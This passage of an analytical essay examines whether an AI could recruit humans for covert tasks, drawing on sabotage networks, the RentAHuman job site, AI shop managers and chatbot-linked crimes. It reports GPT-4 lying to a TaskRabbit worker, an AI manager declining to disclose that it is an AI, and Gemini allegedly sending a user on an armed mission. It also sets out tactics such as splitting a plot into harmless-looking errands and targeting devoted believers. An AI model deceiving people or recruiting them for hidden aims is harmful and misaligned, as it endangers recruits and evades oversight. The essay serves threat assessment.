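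Gangs hire in a similar way, and for them the recruit's age is an advantage. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls the trade "violence-as-a-service". It reported in 2024 that minors were involved in more than 70% of criminal markets. In April 2025 it set up a task force with Sweden and several other countries, which had made 193 arrests after six months:

| Role | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
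| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| People who carried out or planned the violence | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers, such as those who supplied transport or weapons | 40 | 21% |
| Instigators, who ordered it | 6 | 3% |

The small number of instigators arrested fits the idea that remote hiring protects the person at the top, although there are also fewer of them to arrest. The number of recruiters arrested suggests that police can find people who recruit online. An AI that did the recruiting itself might also be found, although, unlike an AI, those recruiters had physical addresses.

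Children usually face lighter punishment than adults, so L in the model is smaller for them, and they are probably worse at judging q. A 15-year-old may agree to something that an adult with a job would refuse, even if the employer isn't trustworthy. A gang's offer may also come with status in a group he already admires, which an unknown recruiter could not give him.

### What the handlers get for their money

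The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the work is poor. In *The scale of Russian sabotage operations against Europe’s critical infrastructure*, the IISS study of August 2025, Edwards and Seidenstein found that recruits were often badly trained or equipped, so police detected them or they failed. In a Lithuanian case that ICCT describes, a network attacked a maker of military equipment twice in September 2024. The second pair of men travelled from Spain but failed to set the equipment alight.

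Russia can tolerate failures because disruption is part of its aim. AP's sources said that even foiled plots count as a success for Moscow, since each one uses up police time in several countries. The head of one large European intelligence service said that Russian interference now takes as much of his agency's time as terrorism. An AI that needed a particular server moved or a particular document copied would gain nothing from a failed attempt, even one that took up police time.

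Russia has so far failed in its larger aim. The IISS found that the sabotage hadn't significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending has risen. Arrests haven't stopped the campaign, though. Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals* (2026) reports the IISS's view that arrests can disrupt the networks of recruits but are unlikely to deter the intelligence services behind them.

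The quality of the work may be improving. The IISS now describes a second group of semi-skilled recruits, more of whom use complex methods such as explosive devices with timers or remote detonators. Russia has also begun to use whole gangs. Masked men set fire to a Starlink satellite ground station in Poland in September 2026, and Turkey later detained 85 members of a criminal group in connection with the attack, according to The Insider. A gang brings its own discipline and contacts, so the state has to make a deal only with its leaders, though they would want to know who was paying.

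Few people in these cases had important jobs. Most of ICCT's large diaspora group were unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. Cases of successful recruits in sensitive posts are less likely to become public, because a government may prefer to keep the damage secret and a careful insider is harder to catch. But operations against high-priority targets still seem to need professionals. According to the IISS, Russian intelligence officers carry out the highly skilled operations themselves.

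### Cutting a large project into small jobs

An AI could try to reduce the need for trust by dividing a large plan into errands that each look harmless. An errand needs little trust if the recruit sees no danger in it, the recruiter can check the result from a distance, and it doesn't matter what the recruit says afterwards. It also helps if someone else can repeat the errand when the first recruit fails.

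The closest real case is a 2024 plot to send incendiary parcels through delivery companies. Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline* reports four attacks, of which two sent parcels on cargo planes from Vilnius to the United Kingdom and two sent them by lorry to Poland. Fifteen suspects had joined separately through Telegram after being promised cryptocurrency. None of the parcels caught fire in the air. The plot shows that strangers can carry and post parcels for a serious attack, but it also needed people who couldn't easily be replaced. AP reports that the man accused of coordinating it had a background in smuggling guns and explosives and links to at least four other plots.

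An AI could take over much of the coordinator's work. If each recruit needs five hours of messages a week, 15 recruits would keep two officers busy full-time, while software could handle them at almost no cost. Russia's supply of handlers limits its campaign, but wouldn't limit an AI's. The AI would still depend on recruits to carry out the tasks.

Suppose a plan has ten pieces, all of them necessary, and each recruit does his piece correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that the police catch each recruit with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The planner can hire more than one person for each piece:

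| People per piece | Total recruits | Every piece gets done | Nobody is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 2 | 20 | 66% | 36% |
| 3 | 30 | 92% | 21% |

As with spare intermediaries, extra recruits make the plan more likely to work but less likely to stay hidden. If the pieces can wait, the planner is better off hiring a replacement only after a failure, which takes longer but uses fewer people. An arrest also matters less when the recruit knows nothing, though investigators can still learn something from his phone and what he was carrying. The calculation overstates the planner's chances because it leaves out the need for someone to fit the pieces together, and that person can see what they make.

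Skilled work is hard to split into tasks that hide its purpose, because a person who can do the work usually understands it. Written expertise is an exception. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consulting company and paid Americans with government or military backgrounds for reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. Each report looked like ordinary consulting. A US court sentenced him to 14 months in prison in 2020. But an AI could write most such reports itself. It would need people mainly for manual skills, which take practice and are difficult to teach to a beginner by text message.

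Keeping a task secret for years is even harder. Someone who posts a parcel finishes before they have time to get curious, but someone who looks after a building full of computers sees it every week. If each caretaker has a 1% chance a month of talking to someone who could expose the plan, one caretaker has a 70% chance of keeping the secret for three years. The chance that five caretakers all keep it is 16%. Replacing the caretakers every month doesn't solve this, because each replacement is another person who has seen the building.

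Access to guarded places depends on an employer's existing trust, so recruiting more outsiders can't make up for the lack of an insider. The recruits ICCT studied photographed infrastructure from outside and burned buildings that anyone could walk up to. But insiders sometimes accept remote offers. In early 2025, Israeli authorities accused a reservist in an Iron Dome air defence unit of passing classified material to an Iranian handler he knew online.

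Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst with a top secret clearance, sold military documents to a man who had contacted him through a freelance work site and claimed to represent a consulting firm. He received about $42,000 for at least 92 documents, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Documents suit small paid tasks because an insider can sell them one at a time, starting with something that hardly seems secret. A recruiter who wants a guard to open a door has to ask for the whole favour at once.

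## What happened when AI agents hired people

The recruiters in those cases were human, but AI agents have hired people too, mostly for lawful work with little pay and no obvious danger. These hires can't show whether anyone would commit a serious crime for an AI, but they show how people respond when an AI offers them a job and how much those offers depended on humans.

### A worker who asked about robots

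The best-known early case comes from a safety test of GPT-4. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether it could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. When the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the customer was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

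Later accounts of the test make clear that the researchers did much of the work, though people often cite it as an AI hiring and deceiving someone by itself. The researchers suggested trying TaskRabbit, and one of them used the site for the model because it couldn't browse the web, but the model came up with the lie itself.

The worker had good reason to be suspicious, since a CAPTCHA exists to tell people from machines, but accepted the first answer. Only a few minutes' work was at stake, so further checks weren't worth the trouble. The worker also had little need to trust the customer, because TaskRabbit handled the payment.

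### A job site with far more workers than jobs

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for errands, opened in early February 2026. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the site soon claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active AI agents. Few of the workers seemed to have connected the cryptocurrency account they needed to get paid. The first jobs The Decoder found included $100 for holding a sign in public that said an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find confusing.

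The site's own count of workers reached 539,000 about two weeks after the launch and about 776,000 in July. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* reported more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had nearly stopped. A profile takes little effort to create, and many of these people may never have looked for work there.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded and examined all 303 job offers ("bounties") that were public on the site on 20 February, the oldest of which was two weeks old. One offer can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 offers had 12,049 places in total. The home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties" that day, so the site apparently counted each place as a separate job.

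Excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. More than a third of the offers paid less than $10.

The researchers could tell how each offer had reached the site. Some posters used the website as a person would. Others used an API key, which lets any program post jobs, or MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Software had therefore posted at least 99 of the 303 offers, or about a third:

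| How the offer was posted | Offers | Applications | Applications per offer | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 21,393 | 105 | 1.1% |
| API key | 52 | 4,906 | 94 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 3,654 | 78 | 0.3% |
| All | 303 | 29,953 | 99 | 0.8% |

The averages are misleading because one offer alone drew 7,815 applications. The median was 29.

The paper also gives a total of 50,953 applications, which doesn't match the 29,953 here. The smaller number is more likely to be right, because it equals the sum of the three channels and fits the stated 5.3% of viewers who applied. The larger one may be a typo. The figures for places filled also conflict. The table's 0.8% comes to about 96 places, while the 295 in the text, which seems to be a count of places, would be 2.4%. On either figure, there were at least a hundred applications for every place filled.

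Enough people were clearly willing to work for these agents, but in February 2026 few agents had money to spend or any task that needed a person. Such weak demand is odd if AI systems badly need people for physical work. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs runs businesses with AI managers, told Time that AIs would be "bottlenecked by physical labor", which may become true.

### Who was posting the jobs

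An offer posted by software need not come from an AI acting on its own. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a person can write a script that uses an API key, or approve what an AI model posts. Some website users may also have been bots, so the researchers call their one-third figure a lower bound. That bound applies only to the use of software. The share of offers that an AI decided to make could be higher or lower than one-third.

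They found several signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 offers under three names, including "Claude", usually less than half a minute apart. Among the offers posted by software, 42% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17% of those from the website. Many offers also had nearly identical titles. These signs are good evidence that a program submitted the jobs but weak evidence that an AI chose them, because a person running a simple script would leave the same signs.

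Seven offers came from an automated system called GroundAssist, which asked workers to phone a public institution, such as a library, and confirm its opening hours. Some of its instructions gave an address for reporting results that works only on the computer running the program, so no worker could have used it. Apparently nobody read the instructions from a worker's point of view before they were sent.

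A few other offers at least look like the work of an agent:

- "Clawdia" wanted somebody to meet a particular person at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.
- "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with detailed measurements, and explained, "I need a body." It got 31 applications.
- "Cursor Agent", apparently an AI assistant inside a programmer's code editor, posted seven software and design tasks, possibly without the programmer's knowledge.

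Any of these could be a person having fun. If the last one was genuine, the programmer may have been an unwitting intermediary of the kind described earlier.

The workers had little chance of telling whether an offer came from a person or from software. The site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 offers, so at least 96 of the 99 that came from software had that label. The applications therefore don't show that people are as willing to work for an AI as for a person. But everyone who signed up had joined a site with the slogan "Robots need your body", so the possibility of an AI employer hadn't put them off.

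### Work done and never paid for

To see the process from the worker's side, one researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid.

The site advertises that it holds payments in escrow, but escrow protected nobody here, because the poster does not have to pay until they accept a worker. If applying for a job involves doing it, the poster can take the result and ignore the applicant. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled, and Mehta and Deshkumar think this kind of cheating may be widespread. One trial is weak evidence for that, and some posters may have closed an offer because nobody suitable applied, or paid a worker outside the site.

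Requiring people to finish a job before they are accepted for it can only work for tiny tasks. If a poster accepts one applicant in a hundred and the job pays $25, each applicant can expect 25 cents, so he should bother only if the job takes less than 25 cents' worth of his time. Following a page takes a few seconds and might be worth doing, but carrying a box across town wouldn't be. An AI that wanted errands done would have to accept people first and commit the money.

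### People who applied for dubious jobs

Some of the work was plainly improper. The two researchers classified all 303 offers independently and settled their 24 disagreements by discussion. The largest group of suspect jobs, 12 offers at a median of $10, involved checking facts or places. Eight offers were for opening accounts in bulk or on somebody else's behalf, and another four were for standing in for someone else professionally. The most explicit of those four offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to attend job interviews and daily team meetings under another person's profile, which resembles the help that North Korea's IT workers bought from Americans.

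These offers attracted at least as many people as the ordinary ones. The median offer had 29 applications. One for new email and telephone accounts had 87, one for help with one-time login codes had 79, a posting linked to the interview job had 72, and one that paid $150 for a verified account on a financial platform had 35.

This is the closest the study comes to testing the sceptics' second premise, that people give risky help only to those they trust. The applicants had no reason to trust the posters. But applying was free and didn't commit them to anything, and some may have misunderstood what the job was for or hoped to cheat the poster. The study can't show how many would have done the work. The people who wanted someone to attend interviews under another person's name were also probably human, since that offer came through the website.

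Basic screening could have stopped many of these offers. The researchers wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging certain words or requests to move the conversation to another app, and applied them to the same 303 offers. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers had classified 51 of those as abusive. The rules would probably do worse on new offers, because the researchers already knew what the abusive ones looked like when they wrote the rules. A careful poster could also rephrase a request to avoid being flagged, and a request to collect a parcel would pass as it is.

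The figures cover two weeks on a new and heavily publicised site. More than half of the offers came in the site's first five days, when curiosity was presumably highest, and the share posted by software fell to 24% afterwards. The researchers couldn't see private messages between posters and workers, where any serious recruitment would probably take place.

### A shop with an AI manager

An AI agent in San Francisco has hired people for lasting jobs. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run businesses, rented a shop in the Cow Hollow district. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

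Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Some candidates got an offer after that single call.

When an applicant remarked that they couldn't see Luna's face, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" But it didn't always volunteer this. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna said being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones before they had read about the role. Luna apparently expected to lose applicants by being open, and wrote its advertisement accordingly. It may have been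 wrong, but a human manager with the same motive would have done much the same.

Luna was still more honest than GPT-4 had been with the TaskRabbit worker. The difference may come from training, or from the situation: GPT-4 was trying to get past a CAPTCHA, while Luna was already talking to a candidate and had nothing to lose by being honest. A model's behaviour in a legitimate job is also weak evidence of what it would do if it had something to hide. Claudius, an earlier Claude-based shopkeeper that Andon Labs ran in Anthropic's offices, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

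Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had hired three people by August, and describes the one it interviewed as part-time. Outside contractors also did business with Luna, which commissioned a mural and arranged a security system and rubbish collection.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm along the same lines, with an AI manager called Mona. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers. The staff soon had reason to doubt its judgment. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers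 could see the strange things Mona had bought.

### The employee who was usually late

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna's logs, which Time saw and Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* summarises, show that it first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a member of Andon Labs's staff asked it to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit", which Petersson admitted was a leading question. People at the company reviewed the decision, and a person told the employee, since Luna thought the news was best delivered in conversation.

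Andon Labs then replayed the situation with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same decision. That makes it less likely that the result was specific to one model, but if the replay included the leading question, those models may have been following the hint.

The employee had been testing the limits for some time. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) describes how Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. It could follow events through cameras and messages, but it had no effective way to make anyone obey. Luna also struggled to choose a replacement, recommending a candidate who had already missed an interview and might not have been qualified.

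Luna stayed lenient even after the dismissal. In July, when the shop was running on a newer model, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress" and recorded no issue.

Anonymous recruiters can rarely punish anybody, but Luna had an employer's power to dismiss people and hardly used it. An AI that picked unreliable people and let them ignore instructions would do badly at any scheme that depended on people being on time or keeping quiet. This weakness may well be temporary, because Petersson says developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

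Luna's errors also affect whether a recruit would trust its competence. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a shopfront in California. A shop assistant can tolerate such mistakes because he still gets paid, but someone Luna had asked to help with a theft would have to rely on a planner that forgot its own rules. A few weeks of working for Luna would be enough to put him off.

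### Why people stayed in the job

Neither of the shop workers journalists interviewed seemed to have much faith in Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". The other, Felix Carson, told Time that being managed by an AI was "nauseating", but that he was there because he needed work.

Both remarks make sense once it is clear whom the workers were relying on. Andon Labs is their legal employer, guarantees their pay and gives them the protections that other workers have. The company also stood behind nearly everything else:

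| Part of the business | What Luna did | What Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Signed the employment contracts |
| Wages | Planned the shifts | Guaranteed the pay |
| Premises | Chose the stock, brand and opening hours | Signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month |
| Spending | Ordered goods on the company card | Provided the money and approved some purchases |
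| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

The three-year lease alone comes to $270,000, almost three times Luna's whole budget. The landlord did not have to decide whether to trust an AI with that debt.

In the acceptance model, p, the chance of being paid, is close to 1 because Andon Labs runs the payroll, and q, the chance of disaster, is about zero because the work is legal and safe. The wage then only has to exceed c, which here is the value of the worker's time plus whatever extra he would want for putting up with an AI. Even someone who didn't trust Luna at all would accept if the wage was high enough. The shop is therefore good evidence about c. Carson, who needed the money, stayed even though he disliked having an AI boss. But the shop is hardly any evidence about p or q, which would decide whether someone took a risk for an AI with no company behind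 it.

RentAHuman comes closer to testing p, because its workers often didn't know who was offering the money. But the site held the funds and backed the offer with its name. The one documented attempt to earn money ended without pay. In both cases, q was too small to matter to the worker, except in the account and impersonation jobs, which drew only applications.

Neither of them involved an AI that had to find its first human helper alone. Luna started with a liaison, Leah Stamm, who handled money matters. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks its board for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Time reported that an Andon Labs employee regularly steered Luna. Time's version deserves more weight because its reporters had seen the logs, while Luna was answering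 critics who thought the shop was a stunt.

The shop lost money under this arrangement, and its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. A business without an owner willing to bear such losses might soon have had trouble paying its staff. Andon Market was still open in early December, with Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2, when KQED visited for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*.

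An AI in Luna's position that turned against its owner would already have people who did what it asked, at least some of the time, because a company they trusted paid them for it. It wouldn't need to win their trust again for an unusual errand that looked like part of the job. Andon Labs guards against this with software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks a rule. The founders told Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, that they monitor every interaction because the shop exists to study the agent. An ordinary employer wouldn't be studying its agent and might check only the large decisions. Luna told Sherwood News that it refers big purchases, changes to opening hours and shifts in policy to the board, which wouldn't include sending an assistant to collect a parcel for $25.

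## When people know that the recruiter is an AI

The staff of Andon Market knew that their manager was an AI, but a company backed it and paid their wages. An AI without such a company has to choose whether to admit what it is. If it poses as a person, it can win trust quickly, as the week of friendly chats with a hidden AI showed, but one slip can expose it. Being open removes that risk, but some people may not want to deal with a machine.

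### Choosing between people and bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people in Britain and the United States. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points, sent two "candidates" the same written question and read their answers. The selector could then keep the points or invest them in one candidate. If the selector invested, the researchers tripled the points and the candidate decided how many of the 30 to give back. Candidates could promise anything in their answers, but the promises were not binding.

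In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were GPT-4o bots. The researchers explained the rules to the bots but didn't tell them to be generous. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates returned 11.4. The table shows how often selectors chose each kind of candidate. In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points.

| Experiment | Did selectors know which were bots? | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
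|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | All | 41% | 45% |
| Second | Yes | First two | 36% | 53% |
| Second | Yes | Second half | 54% | 39% |
| Third | No | Second half | 50% | 41% |

When the bots were hidden, their generosity helped them little at first. Selectors expected about 13.7 points from them, over five fewer than they received, because they attributed some of the bots' good behaviour to people and some of people's bad behaviour to the bots. An honest AI that passes as human would share its reputation with human strangers in the same way.

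When an icon marked the bots, selectors avoided them in the first two rounds, although they expected at least as much money back from a bot as from a person. Their reluctance therefore came mostly from distaste, not doubt about being repaid. In the acceptance model, distaste adds to c, the cost of taking part, but does not change p, the chance of being paid, so a slightly better offer might overcome it. The preference reversed later in the game, after selectors learned that bots returned what they promised and that people tended to return less.

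Both differences were moderate, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and with only 15 groups neither was far from what chance could produce. But the third experiment, which ran for 18 rounds instead of ten, found the same early dislike and later preference. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people cooperated less with a partner they knew was an AI, or undervalued good advice they knew came from one. Most of that research looked at single encounters, which resemble the first two rounds. Luna's reluctance to mention in a job listing that it was an AI makes sense if most applicants have never worked for one.

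Selectors met new candidates each round and couldn't follow individuals, so they learned how bots behave in general. Outside the laboratory, an AI that identifies itself as one would start with a reputation that other AIs had earned. A dishonest AI could exploit that reputation without spending years building one. However, an AI that asks for help with a theft is behaving unlike the AIs that earned the trust, and a sensible recruit would notice. The game also paid a bonus of at most £9 and showed the result within minutes, while a recruit in a serious crime might wait months to learn whether the AI had kept its word.

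### How well an AI can argue

Recruiters also have to persuade people, and the best AI systems now seem to do this better in writing than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with 295 human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In three of the four studies, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the other person rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The table shows how much more, on average, the AI and human persuaders each shifted these ratings than a neutral chat did, and how much larger the AI's shift was than the humans'.

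| Human persuaders | Shift achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, which reduced its lead but didn't eliminate it.

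The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A recruit's sense of whether a fluent stranger was lying would therefore be unreliable.

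When the researchers contacted people again, in most cases ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed someone to stay loyal or keep a secret would probably have to keep talking to them.

In the fourth study, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither effect was detectable.

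The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them what they thought. Long replies that arrived almost instantly probably gave the AI away to some people, but the study can't show how participants would have reacted if they had been told. Hackenburg and colleagues mention other research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A label may matter more on a job offer, because readers can judge a policy argument without caring who wrote it, but the main thing they need to know about a job offer is the writer's intentions.

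### Why a donation is not a risk taken for the asker

A donor hardly has to trust whoever asks, because the money goes to Save the Children, a well-known charity with a long record, and the asker gets none of it. Participants could lose at most a pound, which they had received minutes earlier. A recruit has to trust the asker to pay him, plan competently and not be setting a trap, and information about good causes can't settle those questions.

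Persuasion could still matter a great deal, because small changes in belief can change the decision. In the $500,000 theft, the recruit thought he had a 20% chance of disaster and needed to be 80% sure of his pay. If an AI convinced him that the chance of disaster was 15%, he would need to be only 60% sure. But an undercover officer would give him the same reassurances, and could use an AI to write them, so a careful recruit should ignore them. The results from the participants who could barely detect false claims suggest that many people aren't that careful, although those participants had no reason to check claims that could cost them at most a pound.

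The participants were also paid to take part in the conversation, which typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, whereas a stranger who gets an unexpected message can delete it. The people who talk to an AI for hours without being asked are mostly users of chatbots and companion apps, so the cases closest to recruitment involve them.

### Encouraging a plan that already existed

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. About three weeks earlier he had joined Replika, an app that lets people create an artificial companion, and had named his companion Sarai. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Krook argues that a person who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English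 courts can treat just a few approving words as encouragement.

The judge set out the order of events in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, and had applied for jobs in the military and police partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, 23 days before he joined Replika. Gizmodo reports that prosecutors claimed he hadn't decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai, but the purchase suggests his preparations were already well advanced.

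Sarai reassured him when he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, but it had also told him that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he gave up because he remembered this. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution thought that the chatbot's support might have strengthened his intentions, so it probably had some influence, but no evidence suggests that it gave him the idea.

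Sarai had also told Chail that it was "a robot through and through". This made little difference, because by then he had become psychotic. The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail believed an angel was communicating with him through the chatbot and that he would join Sarai after death. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody.

Some American lawsuits allege that ChatGPT similarly reinforced violent or obsessive beliefs. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes a claim that the chatbot agreed with Stein-Erik Soelberg that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself. In Mint's *Woman sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT fuelled ex-boyfriend’s stalking behaviour after breakup*, a woman alleges that it called her manipulative and unstable, and that her former partner used this to justify harassing her. Courts would have to decide how much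 the chatbot contributed. Even if the claims are true, both men were pursuing their own grievances rather than doing anything the chatbot needed.

Encouragement of this kind would help an AI only if someone already wanted to do what it needed. To get a particular file copied, the AI would have to find someone with access to the file and a reason to copy it, or give someone with access a reason.

### A mission on the chatbot's behalf

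Jonathan Gavalas's case comes closer to recruitment, because the alleged mission was meant to benefit the chatbot itself. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* (2026) reports his family's claim that Gemini began to talk to him as a lover and convinced him that he had to free it from captivity.

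According to the complaint, the chatbot sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport in late September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He drove more than 90 minutes, armed with knives, but no truck came. Court Watch reports that when he told the chatbot, it allegedly declared the mission compromised and called it off. He died by suicide three days later. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2026) that AI was "sending people on real-world missions".

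Google disputes the account, saying that Gemini had told Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Both sides could be partly right, because a chatbot can admit to being an AI and also claim to be conscious. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* quotes the complaint's allegation that Gemini called itself a "fully-sentient ASI", meaning an artificial superintelligence. If so, telling Gavalas that it was an AI would not have served as a warning.

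These are one family's allegations in a claim for damages, though The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that the Wall Street Journal had seen chat transcripts and that the missions used real addresses. If the complaint is accurate, a man who knew he was talking to an AI took up weapons for it without an offer of money. That would be fairly strong evidence against the claim that people take risks only for a party with a known identity and a track record.

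It is much weaker evidence that Gemini was recruiting him for a plan. The truck and the robot seem to have been inventions, and the complaint itself, as quoted in Mint's *Father sues Google after Gemini chatbot allegedly encouraged son to kill himself*, calls him "an armed operative in an invented war". The simplest explanation is that the chatbot kept extending a story that held his attention. An AI with a real plan would have needed to know where a real object was and what he should do with it.

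### People who would help because it is an AI

Most recruits see it as a drawback that their recruiter is an AI, or don't care. Recruits by conviction help because the recruiter is an AI, so it would lose them if it posed as a human. They may love a particular persona, think that an AI is conscious and wrongly confined, or want AIs to have more power.

In the acceptance model, conviction lowers c, as a grudge does. A believer who expects no pay doesn't need to trust the AI to pay him. But for the theft that carries an expected loss of $400,000, helping would have to be worth more than $400,000 to him for its own sake. That would be absurd for a stranger's cause, but perhaps not for someone he thinks of as a captive spouse. The Miami Herald reports that Gavalas was paying $250 a month for the premium version of Gemini, so the money went from the helper to the company that ran the AI.

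Someone who wants to help an AI out of conviction still has to judge whether its plan will work and whether he is really talking to that AI. An undercover officer or a fraudster could pose as a captive AI, using a commercial chatbot to produce fast replies at any hour. Proving which system it is would be less risky for the AI with a true believer than with anyone else, because he is the least likely to report it to its developer.

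Online groups devoted to chatbot personas suggest that some people can be recruited by what they know is an AI, but not that they would take serious risks for it. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's blog post, summarises The Verge's account of research by Adele Lopez, who coined the name "spiralism" for a pattern she found across thousands of conversations. Users described a mystical force called the Spiral, talked about AI rights and felt a duty to spread the word. Some started websites, newsletters or custom bots to keep the ideas alive. In Lopez's account, the chatbots recruited these people.

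The AIs recruited the believers mostly for publicity, and didn't get much, since many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Like the users who demanded GPT-4o back, the believers did things that were legal and mainly took time. The blog's account of Lopez's findings is third-hand, and similar messages in many conversations don't show that one system was coordinating them, since models trained on the same text may drift towards the same themes and users copy each other's prompts.

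People who believe in a human cause, such as the pro-Kremlin saboteurs, have done more. But they had a government, a war and often old comrades to sustain their belief, and a person devoted to a chatbot may have no support beyond the chatbot itself.

### The arithmetic of reach

An AI that talks to enormous numbers of people needs only a tiny share of them. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million would take a serious risk for it. That makes 1,200 people. Nobody has measured this rate, and the result changes in proportion to it. The last column assumes that one willing person in 1,000 has access to something that the AI needs, such as a particular laboratory or server room:

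| Share willing to take a serious risk | Willing people | Willing people with the right access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.12 |

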